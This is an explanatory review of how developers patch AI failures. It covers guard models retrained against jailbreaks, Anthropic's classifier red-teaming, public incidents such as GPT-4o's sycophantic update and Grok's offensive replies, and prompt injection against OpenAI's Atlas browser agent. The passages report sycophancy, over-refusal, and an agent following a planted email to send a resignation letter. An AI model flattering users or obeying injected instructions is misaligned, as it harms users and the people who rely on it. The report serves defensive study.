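Much of this reach came from the variants. When the team retrained the guard model on copies of the original example alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the same and changed strategies. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a better language model to write the variants helped less. The strongest model left about 40% fewer successful attacks than the weakest, but results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

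Peng and colleagues also tried four other patches on the same attacks. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match the reported jailbreaks and their variants, and the system blocked any prompt that fitted a pattern. With one example per strategy, this cut successful same-strategy attacks more than 15-fold, but its effect shrank much more on the changed versions than the retrained guard model's did. A patch can fix one wording and miss its paraphrases, as Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment also illustrates.

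All five patches increased refusals of harmless prompts, by an amount that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The retrained guard model had the smallest increase, partly because the team adjusted it after training to refuse about as often as before. The test was also relatively easy, because its harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which the collectors had filtered inappropriate content. Harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, such as a novelist's question about poison, would be a harder test of over-refusal. The guard model had also trained on other WildChat prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that it may partly have learned what those prompts look like.

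### Learning without forgetting

A developer has to patch the same guard model repeatedly, and each patch may damage what the model learned before. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AdaptiveGuard* with ten kinds of jailbreak.

They first measured how well an existing guard model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, stops unfamiliar attacks. It stopped 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When they disguised the same prompts using three kinds of jailbreak, it stopped 50%, 20% and 12%.

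AdaptiveGuard is a guard model built from a modified GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters and a detector for unusual inputs. The network represents each prompt as a list of numbers. The detector measures how far this list is from the averages for safe and unsafe prompts in the training data, allowing for how much the training prompts vary. If a prompt is further from both averages than nearly all the training prompts are, the detector flags it and the guard model trains on it.

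For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers updated the guard model on one flagged attack at a time and tested it on 50 others. It reached its best result after a median of two updates, though the slowest kind took 38. Llama Guard, trained the same way, took a median of four. At its best, the guard model stopped all 50 attacks for most kinds and 90% for the hardest. These results support Peng and colleagues' finding that a guard model can learn a lot from one or two examples.

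*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills when a network trains on new material. A guard model could start letting through attacks it used to stop or blocking requests it used to allow. Small losses would add up. If each patch removed 1% of the guard model's remaining skills, 100 patches would remove about 63% of the original ones.

Yang and colleagues measured forgetting with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of blocked prompts that really were unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe prompts that the guard model blocked. The formula is

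F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A guard model gets a high score only if both are high. On 954 plainly worded prompts from the collection used for its original training, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% after the updates, and Llama Guard scored 80%. That gap is poor evidence about forgetting, since AdaptiveGuard had trained on similar prompts. The change in AdaptiveGuard's own score is more relevant, and it was at most 0.4 percentage points during the updates.

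The training method made a larger difference. AdaptiveGuard normally keeps its original parameters fixed and trains a few added ones. When the team retrained all the parameters instead, AdaptiveGuard stopped every new attack in the tests, but its F1 score on the original kind of prompt was only 80%.

That score may be much worse than it sounds. The test contained 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. A guard model that blocked all 954 would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, which gives an F1 score of 80.3% if F1 is calculated for unsafe prompts in the usual way. The fully retrained guard model may therefore have been blocking almost everything. Even a score of 85% leaves the amount of over-refusal uncertain. A guard model could reach it by catching 80% of unsafe prompts and blocking 17% of safe ones, or by catching 90% and blocking 44%, so developers should measure refusals of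 harmless requests separately.

The researchers also trained one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten kinds of attack in turn. It stopped 100% of the test attacks of each kind, or 98% on average if training on each kind ended once it was stopping 95%. They conclude that the guard model retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But they describe testing each kind after the updates for that kind, so the tests could miss a loss caused by later training. Checking for such losses would require repeating all ten tests at the end.

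If the detector chooses the training examples, most of them could also be ordinary prompts. In a test where just over half of the prompts were jailbreaks, it caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be real attacks. A guard model that treated every flagged prompt as an attack would then mostly learn to block ordinary requests. The update experiments avoided this problem by using only real jailbreaks that the detector had caught.

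### Automatic updates in a real product

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, uses this approach commercially but has people check the examples first. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been the company's main way of updating its guard model since April 2026.

An update begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new kind of jailbreak or a harmful subject that the guard model does not cover. They supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, all the harmless examples are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. For instance, a guard model being trained to block help with illegal gambling is also trained on requests for material that discourages gambling, so it can't succeed just by recognising the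 subject.

Other programs check the labels and adjust the training mixture based on the guard model's current mistakes. Ming and colleagues found that on an unfamiliar threat, the guard model tends to err in one direction, either blocking too many harmless requests or missing too many harmful ones. The system retrains it with a focus on those errors, then uses the results to determine whether it needs further work.

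The company says an update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Staff had previously managed three or four a month, so the pace roughly doubled. Ming and colleagues also report that the 1.7-billion-parameter guard model kept its general ability to screen prompts. These results make fast patching look practical, but several of the researchers worked at Sangfor and outsiders have not repeated the measurements. OpenAI runs a similar cycle of finding and fixing problems for its browser agent.

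### Patching the chatbot without retraining it

A developer can also change a chatbot's behaviour by training a short prefix that goes before every input. It works like a system prompt but is made of learned numbers instead of words. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested 50-token prefixes. Such a prefix adds only about 200,000 numbers to a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, or 0.003% of the model's size, so a company could send it to customers as easily as an ordinary software update.

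The team trained each prefix to make a model imitate a safer one. They trained separate prefixes for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, and each time the patched model came close to the safer model's results. For toxic language and gender bias, they also tried a one-sentence written instruction to give safe or unbiased responses, which helped very little. This is a reason to doubt quick system-prompt edits, although a developer would usually write a longer, more specific instruction, and newer models follow instructions better.

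Training the prefix to copy the safer model's answers kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little. Training it to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones improved safety but made the writing worse. Doing both in sequence produced safe and fluent text.

Arif and colleagues describe such patches as composable, meaning that a company could combine several of them. But in each of their three main experiments, they trained and tested a patch for a single risk, so these results don't show how well a model would behave with three patches at once.

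### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models with a narrower purpose, which is to stop a chatbot from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that staff write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to generate many harmless and harmful examples. The team then varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues generated variations of a reported failure. This method starts from a rule, so it can cover failures that nobody has reported.

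In the first round of testing, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None succeeded, even when Anthropic accepted answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which would make a commercial chatbot almost useless.

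Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing and refused far less. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as expected given how close they are to the forbidden subject. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computing.

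Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page on the same work, also reports a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. The system held out for five days, and then four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic chose not to update the classifiers during the demonstration, so the test measured how long a fixed defence would last, not how well the company could repair one. Defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks often do worse when attackers can adapt.

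Further testing revealed two broad classes of attack against these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced both to the decision to judge the user's input and the chatbot's output separately. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input. This is a good example of patching a fault because it changes the design that made both classes of attack possible.

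To reduce computation, the final system first screens every conversation with a *probe*, a very small classifier that uses the chatbot's internal signals. The chatbot produces these signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The table below compares the two generations, and its figures for vulnerabilities and refusals come from the 2026 tests.

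| | First generation | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0051 |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Outside testing | over 3,000 hours (prototype), about 3,700 hours (demonstration) | about 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | none in the prototype, one in the demonstration, four in the 2026 tests | none |

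A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. Testers found only one in 198,000 attempts on the final system, which is too few for a precise rate. If the system were no better than the older design, they would have expected 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger if we include two intermediate designs that also read input and output together. Testers found eight in 993,000 attempts on all three, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design, so the rate fell by more than half. However, experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

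How much over-refusal improved depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues measured both generations in the same study, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. All these rates are low for an individual user, but at 0.05% a service with 10 million queries a day would refuse about 5,000 of them.

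The study also provides some evidence that stacked defences are less likely to fail together when they are of different kinds. On conversations from earlier attempts to break the system, two separate classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, probably because the probe uses different information. A developer may gain more from adding a different kind of defence than from adding another copy of the first.

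Some attacks that got past the old classifiers also made the chatbot less capable. One lowered its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. This reduces the harm from a successful attack, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that weaken the chatbot less.

### The delay before a failure is noticed

These experiments provide little evidence about how often retraining the chatbot itself causes regressions. They tested changes to guard models or an added prefix, whereas developers often use more post-training for a lasting fix. They also focused more on harmful requests than on failures such as flattery and made-up facts.

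A larger omission is the time it takes to find a failure. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify a harmful answer after sending it. Yang and colleagues trained only on attacks that their detector had flagged, and Sangfor's updates start after staff have confirmed the problem. Anthropic paid its testers to report what they found, but someone who wants a forbidden answer for their own use has no reason to report getting it.

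This delay can matter more than the speed of repair. If a jailbreak succeeds *a* times a day, the number of successes before the patch is

*a* × (days to notice + days to repair).

Suppose people use a jailbreak successfully 1,000 times a day, the developer notices after 30 days, and the repair takes another four days. The jailbreak will succeed 34,000 times before the patch. Cutting the repair to one day reduces this to 31,000, while noticing after 10 days, with a four-day repair, reduces it to 14,000.

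Sangfor has tried to shorten the delay for harmful subjects that its guard model doesn't yet cover. A program looks for conversations unlike those in the training data, groups similar ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30. Even if the program flagged every case, on a service with 10 million queries a day a subject that appears in one query in a million would take three days to reach 30, and one that appears in one query in 100 million would take 300 days. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so staff depend on customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums to learn of them.

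Peng and colleagues think rapid repair works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs many exchanges with the chatbot to cause harm. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the chatbot to swear, before using it for something dangerous, because this gives the developer a chance to notice it in time.

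## Case reports of failures that users found in chatbots

In the laboratory tests, researchers chose the failures and knew exactly when each patch took effect. Once a chatbot is released, someone has to notice a failure first, and the developer then has to find its cause while millions of people keep using the system. Google, OpenAI, xAI and the City of New York have all had to deal with such failures publicly.

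### Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a short answer that a language model writes and Google places above its ordinary search results. The model draws on web pages that the search engine finds, and the answer links to some of them. Google released the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within about two weeks, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. In one, the feature gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. In another, it suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

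Google explained the failures in a blog post. Before the release, its staff had red-teamed the feature, checked its answers to samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of real search traffic. Once millions of people had the feature, they typed many queries that were new to Google, some apparently meant to produce errors. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, and one of the only pages that addressed it was a satirical piece on a geological software company's website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

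This explains why the tests missed these exact queries, but not why they missed the underlying fault, which was that the system took jokes literally when it found little else on a subject. Suppose 10,000 different odd queries would each trigger this fault, and each made up one in 100 million searches. Together they would make up one search in 10,000, so a sample of 10,000 randomly chosen searches would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Google did not publish the size of its samples, so outsiders can't tell whether it was unlucky or tested too little.

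Google said it looks for changes that help with broad sets of queries, including ones it has not seen yet, rather than only fixing queries one by one. By the end of May it had made more than a dozen such changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of query where they weren't helping. It also tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. Most of these changes restrict the feature or its sources and do not improve the model's ability to recognise a joke. Google made them quickly, though, and aimed them at underlying faults rather than single failures.

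The company also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which an Overview appeared, or fewer than about 143 per billion. Violations are Overviews with potentially harmful, obscene or similarly unacceptable content, so the rate does not include answers that are only wrong.

It is hard to tell from this rate how often users saw violations. Google counted each different query once, however many people typed it, and some of the failing queries went viral. It also counted only the violations it found. To establish such a low rate with 95% confidence from a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 21 million Overviews and find no violations. Google says it monitored feedback and outside reports, which would miss anything nobody reported, but it does not explain how it arrived at the figure.

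### How often the Overviews are wrong

In the same post, Google said its tests showed that Overviews were about as accurate as *featured snippets*, the passages it quotes from web pages at the top of some results. It gave no number for either. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 1,508 real search queries about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. If every inconsistency means that at least one of them is wrong, and the two are equally accurate, then each is wrong on at least 16% of the pages where both appear. In some of the inconsistent cases, though, probably neither is wrong. Only 11% of the Overviews contained any medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

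Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions, and had other language models judge the answers. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. In October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, 85% of the answers were right. In February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3, 91% were right. The share of wrong answers fell by 40% in four months, probably because Google had replaced the model rather than patched particular failures.

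The newer version was more likely to give the right answer, but the upgrade seems to have made correct answers harder for users to check. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version, which Google prefers, are within about 3% of their scores on the original. This answers the complaint about errors well, but not the one about typical searches. SimpleQA's questions are meant to be hard, and everyday ones may produce fewer mistakes.

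Another reason the newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong Google answers an hour is probably too high is that it assumes every search produces an Overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million wrong answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour.

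Xu and colleagues then split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the pages the Overview cited. This tests whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. The average Overview made about 13 claims, of which one or two lacked support.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,610 health questions into Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from a collection in which doctors had written marking criteria for each one. Google's Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the doctors' criteria listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days.

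The table sets these results beside Google's violation rate.

| Queries | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unique queries with an Overview, May 2024 | Policy violations that Google found | under 0.000015% |
| Difficult factual questions, February 2026 | Wrong answers | about 9% |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | Claims that the cited pages contradicted | 2.7% |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | All claims without clear support, including contradicted ones | 11.0% |
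| Health questions, September 2026 | Overviews with a claim that doctors had warned against | 22.2% |

The error rate on factual questions is about 600,000 times the violation rate. The two rates come from different years and different kinds of query, so the exact ratio means little, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference. A company can truthfully report almost no violations for a product that gives many people wrong answers every day.

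The health result needs some caution because a language model did the marking, although it agreed with doctors slightly better than they agreed with one another. The questions were also longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words. A general check for factual errors is not enough, since 28% of the Overviews that passed one still contained a claim that the doctors had specifically warned against. Overviews did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% referred the user to care with suitable urgency.

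Xu and colleagues found that the links supported 89% of the claims in the answers, while Oumi found 67% and Agnoli and colleagues found about 57% after correcting for their checker's mistakes. The estimates differ partly because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi used only the fragments that Google's links pointed to. The health questions were also more complex. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and accuracy, so support is a poor guide to whether a claim is accurate.

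Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, looked for harmful answers as well as wrong ones. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes how the non-profit's researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter turned on. They reported that Google's search AI gave instructions for making deepfakes and handled mental health crises poorly, and they rated it an "unacceptable risk" for children. According to *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026), Google replied that the queries were ambiguous, contrived and unlike real use. Both sides may be right, because deliberate searching finds failures that ordinary users seldom meet but that a child in a crisis might.

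### Whether Google's fixes held

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading health information. For the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the Overview listed numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A seriously ill person could wrongly conclude that their results were normal. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Google stopped showing Overviews for that query and for a similar one about liver function tests, but people who typed "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range" still got an Overview.

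Google said in 2024 that it worked on broad sets of queries, and in 2026 that it makes broad improvements, but here it patched individual failures. It removed the Overviews for two queries and left them in place for paraphrases of those queries, then said that it would review the paraphrases too. Google disputes that much needed repair, since its own clinicians judged that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. The British Liver Trust, a charity, replied that the Overviews did not include a warning that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results.

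Google's 2024 restrictions are harder to follow up because it described them only in general terms. It had tightened the conditions for showing Overviews on health questions, yet in September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues got an Overview for 96.4% of their health questions. Google may have relaxed the conditions as its models improved, or the conditions may never have covered questions like these. About 9% of the Overviews in the study cited no source, rising to 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk.

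Google had also limited the use of posts by ordinary users where those posts could mislead. Facebook and Reddit were still the second and fourth most-cited sources in Oumi's test. This doesn't prove that the restriction failed, since a post can be a good source on some topics, such as a band's tour dates. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites and found that those cited in Overviews scored better on average than the other results on the page. Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite for health questions, by a small margin.

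### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

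The update did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI trusted the good measurements over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

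A larger trial would only have given OpenAI a more precise version of the same misleading result. The failure was common, so even a small group of users must have seen it many times. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and they tended to like flattering ones. A specific test for sycophancy could have caught the problem with a few hundred prompts.

The same mistake of treating approval as quality probably helped cause the failure. In post-training, OpenAI had scored this version's responses partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a new signal. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment showing that the sycophancy disappears without the ratings.

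OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night and began a 24-hour rollback on Monday, so users received sycophantic answers for four to five days. OpenAI could fix the problem this quickly because it still had the earlier version and did not have to understand the fault before removing it.

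OpenAI also admitted that it had underestimated the stakes. People had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is a nuisance when a user describes a business plan can be dangerous when the user describes a plan to stop taking medication. The shift in use had therefore made an old weakness more serious before any update made it more frequent. Reliability theory rules out this kind of change when it assumes stable use.

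The rollback removed what the update had added, but the older version was still somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI began to measure sycophancy, and when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. It also reported that such replies had fallen in live use by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using its own definition of sycophancy. They suggest that retraining reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The repair also displeased many users, who missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and OpenAI restored that model for paying customers within days of withdrawing it.

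### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X, so people notice its failures quickly.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. Users spotted the pattern within hours. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation early that morning, bypassing the company's review of such changes. The change never went through testing before release. xAI reversed it and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

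Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update from the night before, which had reactivated outdated instructions. The company tested the instructions separately and found that the harmful ones included lines telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok tended to reply to extremist posts with extremist remarks. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot's replies and then deleted the old code.

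The July failure differed in content from the one in May, but both came from instructions that had reached a live service without adequate checks. The safeguards promised in May did not prevent the July incident. Editing a chatbot's system prompt can quickly fix a failure or cause a new one.

A related failure followed that month, when users asked Grok 4, a new model, for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web, found posts about the July incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. xAI edited the prompt again. Publicity about the earlier failure had caused this one, so no test before July could have included the input that triggered it.

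The abuse of Grok's image editor was a different kind of problem, since the system did what users asked. From late December 2025, people on X replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not change the tool itself. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, and that it would block the creation of such images where they are illegal. After the announcement, journalists could still produce these images through Grok's separate app and website, which gave access to the same model.

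By then, Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, had opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission had opened one on 26 January. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X properly assessed the risks before it added Grok's functions to the network. Requests to undress someone in a photograph were predictable, because apps that do only that had existed for years. The number of possible inputs therefore doesn't excuse this failure, unlike the one involving rocks.

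### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from people who run or want to start a business. Stanley and Lettie (2024) report in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, written for the research organisation MITRE, that the chatbot gave answers that conflicted with the city's own policies even on basic topics, and that a user who followed them could have broken the law. Reporters at The Markup, a news site, published examples in March 2024, including the chatbot's claims that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

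The city added a disclaimer to the website and described the launch as a period of testing. It left the service running, and reporters were still getting wrong answers days after the first story. A disclaimer can reduce the harm from each failure, but only for people who read it and check the answer elsewhere. It doesn't change how often the chatbot fails, and users who have to check every answer against the official page gain little by asking the chatbot first.

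A city official had earlier cited Air Canada's chatbot as an example of what government services could not accept. The chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, and a tribunal made the airline pay. Air Canada had argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said a customer can't be expected to know that some parts of a website are more accurate than others. That is also a good objection to the city's disclaimer.

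Better repairs were available. Chatbots like this usually search a set of documents and then have a language model write an answer from the results. Stanley and Lettie point out that as the set grows, the search is less likely to find all the most relevant documents, and the model is more likely to misstate them. They suggest answering high-stakes questions with responses that staff have approved in advance and leaving only the rest to the model. This would have suited a city service well, because the rules on tips and housing vouchers are few and stable, and a wrong answer about them is expensive.

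MyCity's chatbot stayed in service for more than two years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that his administration would shut it down. He called it functionally unusable and listed the shutdown among the savings that would help close a city budget gap. Shutting down a chatbot ends all its failures, but the city also loses whatever use it had.

### What publicised failures can show

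The time people took to notice these failures varied far more than the difficulty of fixing them. They took hours with Grok, whose replies are public, and a few days with GPT-4o, whose new behavior affected conversations everywhere. They took months with MyCity, where each wrong answer went to one person who had asked because they did not know the rule. A failure may never be reported if only the person it harms sees it and that person believes the answer is correct.

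The famous failures of AI Overviews were absurd answers, but in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content and only 11% were for stated errors. Users are less likely to share screenshots of omissions. Google also says that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, so some reported failures never happened.

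An invented example shows how badly this can distort a count. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 absurd answers a month, and one in 100 gets into the news. It also gives 100,000 subtly wrong answers a month, and one in 100,000 gets into the news. Reporters will publish ten absurd answers for every subtle one, although the subtle ones are a hundred times as common. A developer who set priorities by news coverage would wrongly put the rarer fault first.

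Collections of cases don't show how often failures happen either. Stanley and Lettie searched a database of news reports in June 2024 and kept 52 incidents in which a chatbot's output had done harm or could have. They used these to sort failures into ten categories, such as false information, bad advice and leaked data. This is a sensible use of the incidents because one clear case is enough to establish that a kind of failure exists. But there is no record of how many conversations took place, so a rise in the number of incidents could mean worse chatbots, more users or more interest from reporters.

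The record of repairs is also unrepresentative, though it is hard to say in which direction. Fixes that work usually get no further coverage, while a fix that misses a paraphrase, as with the liver tests, leads to a second story. This makes repairs look worse than they are. However, someone has to try the query again to discover that a fix failed, and most old failures are never retested, so some failed fixes go unreported. Companies also choose which of their mistakes to explain in detail, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is much fuller than most.

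For these reasons, the cases are better evidence against general claims than for them. The GPT-4o update shows that an update can be unsafe even if the users in a trial like it. The liver tests show that a fix announced for a failure may not work when the prompt is reworded. But no number of such cases could establish what share of updates go wrong or what share of fixes keep working. To estimate that, researchers would have to draw updates or failures at random, including unremarkable ones, and test them again months later.

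## Case reports of systems that read the web and act

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody believes it or acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly, because it may send a message or delete a file before anyone has checked the decision.

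### Inputs written by strangers

An agent reads far more than its user types. If it reads 50 web pages of 2,000 tokens each during a task, it receives 100,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic as before, there are 10^500,000 possible inputs of that length, compared with 10^500 for a paragraph. The agent's actions also affect what it reads next, so its inputs can be quite different between two runs of the same task.

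The user's safety depends on who writes the text an agent reads. An agent that sorts a user's email reads messages from anyone who has the address. If a sender includes an instruction, the agent may obey it as if the user had given it. This is called *prompt injection*. The person harmed is usually the user, who did nothing unusual and may never see the instruction.

Suppose that one web page in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and that an agent obeys one in 100 of those it reads. A task that involves reading 50 pages then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hijacked, so a service that handles a million such tasks a day will have about 50 hijacked. A patch that makes the agent one-tenth as likely to obey cuts this to five a day. If attackers respond by planting ten times as many instructions, the number returns to 50. Reliability theory assumes that inputs trigger a fault at a steady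 rate, but here the attackers control that rate.

### The Atlas repair loop

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in. In its agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where the agent may read hostile text. A successful attack could make the agent forward private email, send money or delete files.

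OpenAI built an automated attacker to find such attacks before outsiders do. The attacker is a language model that writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond. The attacker reads the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises and retests the instruction several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that similar ones become more likely.

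In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The automated attacker found some attacks that ran over tens or even hundreds of steps, and some that used strategies absent from OpenAI's human red teaming and from outside reports.

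When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. Staff also use records of these attacks to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions, and other safeguards. By December 2025, OpenAI had sent all Atlas users a model retrained through one round of this process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent caught the resignation attack and asked the user how to proceed.

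This is a sensible way to patch, because it targets classes of attack without waiting for a victim to report one. OpenAI's attacker can also see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't. But stopping an attack the model has trained against is an easy test. OpenAI published no figures on how often new kinds of attack succeeded before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the underlying fault the retraining removed. The laboratory results for guard models suggest that such training can help against attacks beyond the reported examples, though a browser agent is a harder case.

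OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses quickly can reduce the real risk and make attacks harder to carry out.

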